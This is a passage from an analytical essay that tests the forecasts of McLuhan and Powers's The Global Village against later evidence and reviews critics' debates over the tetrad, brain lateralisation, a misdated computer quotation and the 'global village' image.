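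Households now use everything on the list, although shops and offices have survived. The US Census Bureau estimates that online sales made up about 16 per cent of American retail sales in 2024. Work moved home slowly at first. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 19 per cent of employed Americans did some or all of their work at home on the days they worked in 2003. The share was 24 per cent in 2019 and 33 per cent in 2024, according to Fortune's *How Americans spend their time* (2025), and the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts it at 35 per cent for 2025. Much of the technology was ready well before the pandemic forced employers to try it.

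These figures count anyone who did part of the day's work at home. In 2025, 70 per cent of workers still did some of their work at a workplace. Home working depends heavily on the kind of job. Among workers aged 25 and over, 51 per cent of those with a bachelor's degree did some work at home, compared with 19 per cent of those who had only finished high school.

McLuhan's hope that such services would protect the individual has held up less well, because they have become a major source of the records that he and Powers feared. A shop that delivers groceries has a record of the food a household buys, and an employer can monitor a laptop in a spare bedroom.

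### Cable television and home broadcasting

According to Kirkus Reviews, The Global Village forecasts that cable television "should flip over to home broadcasting". The reasoning is probably that cable adds channels until nearly anyone can have one, and viewers then become broadcasters. This had begun on a small scale in the 1970s, when many American cable systems offered public-access channels where local people could show their own programmes.

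The forecast came true after YouTube opened in 2005, as large numbers of people broadcast from home and large audiences watched them. By May 2025, YouTube accounted for about an eighth of all viewing on American television sets, according to the ratings company Nielsen, and streaming as a whole had overtaken broadcast and cable television combined. YouTube's share includes music videos and professional programmes, but also many videos of people talking to a camera in a bedroom.

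The forecast was right that people would broadcast from home, but it is less clear that cable led to this. Home broadcasting spread over the internet, which developed separately and then competed with cable television for viewers. McLuhan and Powers also write that "coaxial cable has been obsolesced" (p. 119, in an extract from Kuhns), because they considered open wireless transmission "truly acoustic". Yet coaxial cables still bring broadband, and with it YouTube, to tens of millions of American homes. Most home broadcasters depend on a few companies that decide which videos to recommend, so they have less independence than "home broadcasting" suggests.

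### Credit as status

*The Global Village* predicted that electronic funds transfer, in which a bank moves money between accounts by computer, would reverse into "an intense state of credit-worthiness as pure status" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews). McLuhan and Nevitt (1973) had already written in *Take Today* that credit ratings drawn from data banks "supersede conventional banking". In a lecture, *Predicting 1983 and the Fourth World*, McLuhan (1975) described how money pushed to its peak "flips into credit". The lecture also gives barter and the potlatch as money's other effects, which confirms the cash tetrad that the index of *The Global Village* only hints at.

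The funds-transfer forecast extends the argument. If every payment depends on a record of the buyer's ability to pay, that record may come to matter more than any single purchase, and a good one becomes a kind of status.

Part of the forecast about credit came true quickly. In 1989, the year the book came out, the American company Fair Isaac introduced the general-purpose credit score now known as FICO. Landlords use credit scores to choose tenants, and in many states insurers use credit records to set the price of car insurance, so a person's credit affects more than borrowing. The clearest example of credit as status is China's Sesame Credit, which an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba launched in 2015. It let people with high scores rent things without a deposit, and members of the dating site Baihe could display their scores to attract partners.

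Ordinary payments fit the forecast less well. In the Federal Reserve's survey of American consumers, credit cards accounted for 35 per cent of payments in 2024, debit cards for 30 per cent and cash for 14 per cent. A debit card is a form of electronic funds transfer, but it spends money the buyer already has. India, which has taken electronic transfer about as far as any country, fits the forecast even less well. Its instant transfer system, UPI, handled about 20 billion payments in August 2025. Most users move money out of a bank account, and they can pay a street vendor by phone without a credit score.

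McLuhan and Powers were right that creditworthiness would become a form of social standing, but probably wrong that electronic transfer would turn into it. Credit scores spread because lenders wanted a cheap way to judge strangers, and they would have wanted one even if borrowers had repaid every loan by cheque. The words "pure" and "intense" in the forecast add nothing measurable.

### The goldfish bowl and the data bank

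McLuhan worried about stored personal records long before he worked with Powers. In *The Medium Is the Massage* (1967), he called the computerized dossier bank "one big gossip column that is unforgiving, unforgetful". *The Global Village* forecasts a "corporate man" who, having seen that electronic espionage is already an art form, "will accept the goldfish bowl as a natural habitat" (p. 114, in Kuhns).

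McLuhan and Powers use "corporate" to mean belonging to a group, so their "corporate man" is not a business executive. They write on page 120 (also in Kuhns) that "specialism will yield to corporate role-playing on a mass scale". The person in the goldfish bowl is therefore probably the role-player of robotism, who has little private self to hide. The closest evidence from factories for a decline of specialism is Labro's finding that plants with more predictive analytics hired more temporary, cross-trained workers. This change in hiring doesn't show how those workers think of themselves.

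The surveillance that The Global Village forecast certainly exists. Phones record their owners' movements, shops and websites record purchases, and in 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much telephone and internet data the agency was collecting. It is harder to say whether people accept this. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 81 per cent of Americans were concerned about how companies used their data, and 73 per cent felt they had little or no control over it. Although 56 per cent said they often agreed to privacy policies without reading them, people who agree because they see no alternative have not come to regard being watched as natural.

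Resistance has also changed the law. In 1967 McLuhan said that the dossier bank allowed "no erasure of early 'mistakes'". The European Union's highest court ruled in 2014 that people could ask search engines to remove some results about them, and since 2018 EU law has given them a wider right to have data deleted. The right has limits, and many records remain, but legislators were able to partly change what McLuhan treated as a property of the technology.

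The forecast about resentment is better. On page 94, in Kuhns, electronic man resents being "an item in a data bank" that others soon forget. This can be true alongside the permanent dossier described in 1967, though the two seem to conflict, because an organization may keep a record for decades and pay no attention to the person it describes.

The British Post Office did this. From 1999 its Horizon accounting software showed false shortfalls at local branches, and courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in them. The Post Office trusted the records over the accused. Some went to prison, and Parliament did not clear most of those convicted until 2024. Cases like this show that the danger described on page 94 was real, but not that resentment is the normal condition of people whose details are in a database, since most of them seldom think about it.

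McLuhan (1979), in *Living at the speed of light*, gave a more exact version of the privacy forecast. He predicted that in the 1980s people would transfer their "whole being to the data bank", privacy would become a "ghost or echo" of itself, and what was left of community would disappear. The date was too early, since most people's letters, photographs and conversations in the 1980s were never stored on a computer. His remark about community also fits badly with the last major forecast about identity in *The Global Village*, that people will become more tribal.

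### Tribal man

McLuhan and Powers write on page 92, in a passage from Kuhns, that data processing will "of necessity" produce a new kind of tribal man. This person will have come through the excesses of left-hemisphere thinking and will still respect the group awareness of the right hemisphere. The change "will take at least a quarter of a century". The forecast follows from the theory of the two spaces, in which people who think in patterns come to see themselves as part of a group.

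The quarter-century in the forecast ended in 2014 if counted from publication, or about ten years earlier if the passage dates from McLuhan's work in the late 1970s. But "at least" sets no final date, so finding no tribal man in 2026 would not disprove the forecast.

The Global Village gives no test for telling the new tribal man from an ordinary person with strong allegiances, so this forecast is hard to check. A defender of it could cite political polarization, online fandoms or nationalist movements, and count their members' loyalty as group awareness. But people often choose these groups as individuals and can leave with a click, unlike members of a tribe. Many people in these groups also show little sign of having outgrown the single fixed viewpoint that McLuhan and Powers blamed on print.

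The Global Village also predicts that the coming way of life will be "largely lived imaginatively on the planet's surface and in outer space". Only about ten people are usually in orbit, but the word "imaginatively" extends the forecast to anyone who has watched a rocket launch on a phone. It is the hardest of the identity forecasts to test against evidence.

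## Whether the tetrad can predict, according to reviewers and later critics

### The first reviews

The first reviewers of *The Global Village* could not compare its forecasts with events, so they mostly judged its prose and its reasoning. Kirkus Reviews found "dense, heavily technological writing", with an occasional insight that recalled why McLuhan had been famous. Publishers Weekly complained of "technobabble" and of "catchy but unsubstantiated generalizations" about Russians, the American economy and the Oriental mind. Its reviewer also thought McLuhan and Powers ignored political realities when they wrote that electronic referendums would "sweep across continents" and that nationalism would fade. Later events have supported that objection, since no such referendum has taken place and nationalist parties have won elections in many countries.

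A. J. Anderson, writing in Library Journal, noticed the "all-over-the-place reasoning" of McLuhan's earlier books, but thought Powers had calmed the prose. Anderson also reported Powers's statement that the book was written between 1974 and 1980 and assembled between 1976 and 1984. If so, the text was about five years old when it came out.

In *The McLuhanesque McLuhan, Esq* (1989), the Los Angeles Times reviewer called *The Global Village* and *Laws of Media* "worthy but overlapping" and advised readers to open them anywhere, "seize the fugitive insight, and run".

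The most favorable review came from the media theorist Paul Levinson, whose 1990 essay "McLuhan's Space" discusses both *The Global Village* and *Laws of Media*. In the extracts collected in Sparrow-Downes and Kuhns's *Passages from the Reviews of McLuhan's Books* (2024), Levinson recommends *The Global Village* "unreservedly" as the best available introduction to McLuhan's thought. He liked that its chapters have beginnings, middles and endings, although he called this a betrayal of McLuhan's "mosaic" style. But Guardiani reports in *Reviewing the Reviews* that Levinson found *Laws of Media* more profound and probably closer to what McLuhan believed.

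Later academic reviewers disagreed about whether the ideas were new or useful. Thomas Cooper found genius and originality in the book, but wrote in 1990 that the global village was turning into a "global slum" and that no awareness of tetrads had slowed this. Eric Mark Kramer argued in 1991 that the philosopher Jean Gebser had already made nearly all of McLuhan's claims about Western and Eastern thought, and made them better. In 1992 the design theorist John Chris Jones reported that statements he first took for vague or facile became clear on a second reading, once he understood the book as a whole. Jones meant this as praise, but it also suggests that readers have to adopt the scheme before its statements make sense, which makes the statements hard for anyone else to check.

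### What a forecast from a tetrad assumes

The publisher's description of *The Global Village*, which Barnes & Noble reproduces, calls the tetrad "a device for predicting the changes wrought by new technologies". Marshall and Eric McLuhan made the same claim in *Laws of Media*, where they called it an instrument for "revealing and predicting" how innovations behave. Mavor Moore quoted that line when he reviewed *Laws of Media* for Books in Canada. To forecast a reversal in this way, an analyst has to assume three things:

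1. Every human artefact has all four effects.
2. A careful observer can work out what the effects are before they happen.
3. The reversal arrives when people use the artefact heavily enough.

Eric McLuhan thought he had strong evidence that the four effects are universal. In the introduction to *Laws of Media*, which Moore quotes, he recalls that a colleague tried the laws on cancer remedies, and that his father and others tried them on business procedures and Newton's laws of motion. "They worked!" he writes. But this can only mean that somebody found four answers each time. A tetrad for a cancer drug could "work" in this sense even if a doctor couldn't use it to predict whether the drug shrinks tumours.

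The McLuhans also appealed to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it. Their challenge to find a fifth law seems to invite such a refutation. Frank Zingrone, a follower of McLuhan, then proposed a five-part version, the "pentad". Guardiani, who defends *Laws of Media*, treats the pentad as the sort of adjustment that the McLuhans allowed for when they called the laws a "heuristic" device, meaning an aid to discovery. That is a reasonable way to treat a checklist, but it gives up the claim that the laws are scientific, which Popper's test was supposed to support. John Fekete, a Canadian literary scholar who admired the book, objected that the McLuhans never explained why the number of laws "will be four".

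The assumption that an observer can see the effects in advance is harder to defend, because an analyst who already knows the outcome can easily describe it as a reversal. The blurb on Fishpond's page for the book gives a tetrad for the high-rise apartment building, which enhances privacy, makes community obsolete, retrieves the catacombs and reverses into a slum. By the time McLuhan and Powers were writing, it was well known that some towers had become slums. St. Louis had begun demolishing its Pruitt-Igoe estate in 1972, less than twenty years after it opened. Most people in Singapore now live in high-rise public flats that have not become slums, so the outcome depends on rents, repairs and management, which the tetrad's four questions do not cover. The blurb's other examples, money turning into credit cards and the telephone into teleconferencing, had also happened before 1989.

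McLuhan had once been more cautious. In *Address at Vision '65*, McLuhan (1966) told a design conference that nobody can perceive a new technology's impact directly. You cannot tell what it is, he said, "until you have seen it do things to the old one". If that is right, an analyst can describe a technology's effects while they are still spreading, but not before they begin.

Two people are also unlikely to fill in a tetrad alike. McLuhan himself gave the computer three different reversals in two books. R. Dreyer Berg and Guardiani both knew his ideas well but disagreed about whether the computer belongs to visual or acoustic space, his main distinction. Berg, who reviewed *Laws of Media* in 1990, called it "the ultimate assembly line" of literate, mechanical culture, which puts it in visual space. Guardiani replied that it was becoming a "random assembler of creative information", which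 puts it in acoustic space.

The phrase "pushed to its limit" protects the method from whatever happens next. Let M stand for the claim that the method is sound, A for the claim that the analyst's answers are right, L for the claim that use has reached the limit, and R for the reversal. A forecast then has the form

if M and A and L, then R

If R fails to appear, at least one of the other three is false, but there is no way to tell which. A defender can always say that the analyst chose badly or that people have not yet used the technology enough. For example, electronic payment has not turned into pure status in India, but a defender could say that India has further to go.

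A single forecast in the book can be wrong without refuting the tetrad. The Los Angeles Times reviewer went further and called McLuhan's overall insight "untestable", because the evidence for it is the whole of human history. But the tetrad can be tested, because it deals with one artefact at a time. Several analysts could answer its four questions separately, after agreeing how much use counts as the limit at which the artefact reverses, and compare their forecasts with those of people who did not use the questions.

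### A way of training attention

Fekete defended the tetrad differently in his review of *Laws of Media*, calling it "a powerful tool for training awareness", whether or not it meets Popper's standard. He could hold this view and still agree with some other reviewers, who attacked the book's claim to be a science. John Sturrock wrote in *The New York Times* that the tetrads "prove nothing", and Bainbridge, a Canadian schoolteacher, found that the McLuhans had failed to show that the study of media is a science.

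Suppose a town plans to take parking payments only by phone. Its councillors will already have thought of the convenience. Asking what the change makes obsolete leads them to the coin machine, and then to drivers who have only coins. Asking what it might reverse into could lead them to imagine drivers delayed by having to download the right app. The questions are useful if they get the councillors to consider these problems before removing the machines, even if the problems are not bound to happen.

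Fekete's defence fits the book's remark that the tetrad makes hidden surroundings visible, and it is probably the best case for the method. But good questions do not show which answer will come true, so the defence does not support firm statements such as the one that companies would have "no other alternative but to decentralize". Researchers could test the defence as a claim about teaching by checking whether students who use the four questions notice more side effects than students who spend the same time thinking without them.

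### The two halves of the brain

Many of the book's forecasts depend on a theory of the brain, though the four questions themselves don't. McLuhan and Powers expected electronic media to move people from left-brain to right-brain habits, which is why so many of their reversals end in acoustic space. Reviewers already disagreed about the idea. In *Books in Canada*, Moore thought brain research seemed to be confirming many of McLuhan's contrasts, while Timothy Buell, in the *Toronto Star*, called the hemispheres the weakest part of *Laws of Media*.

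Brain imaging has since supported Buell. Nielsen, Zielinski and colleagues (2013), in *An Evaluation of the Left-Brain vs. Right-Brain Hypothesis*, analysed resting brain scans of 1,011 people aged 7 to 29. The researchers divided the brain's grey matter into more than 7,000 regions, measured how closely activity in pairs of regions rose and fell together, and looked for connections that were stronger on one side than on the other. Some networks had stronger connections on one side, with language areas on the left and some attention areas on the right. But people whose connections were much stronger on the left in one network were no more likely to have stronger left-side connections in the others, so the study found no left-brained or right-brained people.

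Karolis, Corbetta and Thiebaut de Schotten (2019), in *The architecture of functional lateralisation*, reached a compatible result from a large body of published imaging research. They found that the hemispheres differ along four separate axes, which they labelled symbolic communication, perception and action, emotion, and decision-making. McLuhan and Powers's argument requires a single axis running from sequence to pattern.

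A narrower version of their idea has some support. Fink, Halligan and colleagues (1996) scanned people who were looking at large letters made up of small ones. Activity rose in a visual area on the right side of the brain when people attended to the large letter, and on the left when they attended to the small ones. This split resembles the book's contrast between a whole pattern and its parts, but the same group did not find it when they used pictures of objects.

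There is also evidence that cultures differ in what people attend to. Masuda and Nisbett (2001) showed students animated underwater scenes, and the Japanese students mentioned the background more often than the Americans did. This result could be cited in favour of McLuhan and Powers's contrast between East and West, but the experiment did not examine the brain's hemispheres or show that the alphabet caused the difference.

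Guardiani agreed with Buell about the brain, but argued that linear and acoustic perception are real and complementary even if the hemispheres are the wrong way to explain them. This preserves the book's description of perception but weakens its forecasts. If no brain favors one hemisphere as a whole, electronic media cannot shift it to the other, and McLuhan and Powers would need another reason to expect that new habits "of necessity" follow from data processing.

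### The making of a prophet

After the internet spread, writers asked more often whether McLuhan had predicted it and less often whether he made sense. In *The Virtual Village* (1993), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil wrote that McLuhan "was unaware" of wide area networks of personal computers, telecommunication databases and electronic bulletin boards, and that this made his foresight "all the more remarkable".

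Kurzweil's column appeared in *Library Journal*, which had reviewed *The Global Village* four years earlier. He was wrong about the databases, because McLuhan had written about data banks in 1967 and again in the 1970s. *The Global Village* also has a good deal on data banks and commercial networks, though Powers may have added some of it. Kurzweil was probably right about the bulletin boards, because the first public one opened in Chicago in February 1978, only nineteen months before McLuhan's stroke.

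The one-sentence computer tetrad on page 143 of the book now does more than any other quotation to make McLuhan look like a prophet. It ends with a private line to "specially tailored data of a saleable sort". Rossen, in *Marshall McLuhan, the Man Who Predicted the Internet in 1962*, quotes parts of it as if they dated from that year. Far Out's *We have given up an eye for an ear* quotes the whole sentence and attributes it to *The Gutenberg Galaxy* (1962). In both articles, a second sentence or a small change of wording shows where the quotation came from.

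In the Far Out article, the sentence about the computer follows one in which McLuhan says that "the next medium" may be "the extension of consciousness" and will include television as its content. McLuhan said the first sentence at the Vision '65 conference in October 1965. But in the printed text of that address, he next explains how new technologies turn older ones into art forms, and the sentence about the computer does not appear anywhere. It is also missing from the passage as he reprinted it in 1967, which Kuhns gives in a separate entry.

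Someone joined the two sentences later. The McLuhan estate's dictionary has helped spread the mistake, because Kuhns also prints the joined version and dates all of it to 1965. In that version the data are "speedily tailored" instead of "specially tailored". Rossen and Far Out both have "speedily", so they probably copied the joined quotation without checking the book.

The vocabulary also rules out 1962, because the sentence uses "enhance", "obsolesce", "retrieve" and "flip" in order, and McLuhan did not publish the tetrad until 1975. His description of computers in *The Gutenberg Galaxy* is much less like a search engine. In a passage from Kuhns, he said the world had become "an electronic brain, exactly as in an infantile piece of science fiction", rather than a vast library.

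By Powers's dates, he and McLuhan wrote the sentence between 1974 and 1980, when people could already buy searches of distant databases. The American company Lockheed had been selling them through its Dialog service since 1972, and the legal database Lexis opened in 1973. The sentence is a sharp description of where an existing business was going. That is a smaller achievement than writing it in 1962, when nobody could buy such a search and it would have been an astonishing guess.

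McLuhan's reputation rests on more than this sentence. Wikipedia's article on him said in January 2013 that he had predicted the World Wide Web almost thirty years before its invention, and The Nation's centenary essay *'Fifty Years in the Global Village'* called it "no exaggeration" to say that he predicted the internet. Some of his early remarks are striking. In the 1965 address, he said that photocopying meant "every reader can become both author and publisher", which describes blogging rather well, but he said nothing there about a network that would connect the readers.

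Levinson made a more careful case in "McLuhan's Space". In the extract on the website Spectres of McLuhan, he argues that McLuhan spent his career trying to describe something that only partly existed when he died. McLuhan called it acoustic space, and Levinson identifies it with cyberspace, where a person's "electronic surrogates" can be in any number of places at once. Levinson could make this match only after cyberspace existed and had a name. Cyberspace fits what McLuhan said about telephone callers without bodies, but it fits the rest of acoustic space less well, because McLuhan also meant the world of people who had never seen writing, and they had no surrogates.

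### The quarrel over the village

Critics have objected to the phrase "global village" more than to anything else in the book, although most of them are criticizing McLuhan's general use of it. Chrystall reviews their objections. The Italian novelist and semiotician Umberto Eco accepted that people live in an electronic global world, but denied that it is a village, because villagers deal with one another directly. The cultural critic Mark Dery understood the global village as a paradise and argued that the one that arrived only slightly resembles it. Brian Fawcett, a Canadian writer, thought that McLuhan was too hopeful about television, misjudged the return to tribal life and knew too little about economics.

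Chrystall answers that McLuhan himself saw the village as quarrelsome. McLuhan said it "has more spite and envy" and is "fission, not fusion". In 1960 he suggested that the village might need a "global city" to coordinate it, perhaps with computers, as an airport coordinates flights. He turned to the global theatre in the late 1960s, and then to the flickering television screen, people without bodies and a new religious age. Chrystall concludes that the village described the age of radio and that anyone who applies it to the present is badly out of date.

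This is a good answer to Dery, but it does not meet Eco's objection, because strangers can quarrel as well as neighbours can. A village depends on people knowing each other and having to go on living together, and most people online can leave. Since Eco wrote in 1996, group chats and video calls have made direct long-distance contact ordinary, but mostly among people who already know each other. Chrystall also says that the image is an observation, not a theory, and that whether any individual experiences the world that way is beside the point. That makes the image as hard to disprove as the tetrad, because nobody's experience could contradict it.

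*The Neocolonialism of the Global Village* agrees with Chrystall that McLuhan was "hardly a utopian thinker", but traces his image of the global village to colonial Kenya. In the 1950s, British authorities there forced thousands of Kikuyu, Embu and Meru civilians into guarded villages, and McLuhan drew heavily on colonial research about this policy. On this reading, a global village is a way to govern scattered people through media instead of barbed wire. Kenya may have influenced how McLuhan developed the image in 1962, but he probably did not find it there. Chrystall attributes it to the writer Wyndham Lewis, who described the earth as one big village in *America and Cosmic Man* (1948).

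Chrystall's defence works better for McLuhan than for *The Global Village*. If McLuhan had given up the image of the global village twenty years earlier, it is an odd title for his final statement about the twenty-first century. Chrystall suspects that McLuhan kept the phrase in earlier titles because it sold books, and Powers or Oxford University Press may have chosen this title for the same reason. But the book also predicts that nationalism will fade, which is much closer to the hopeful village that Dery attacked than to the spiteful one in McLuhan's interviews.
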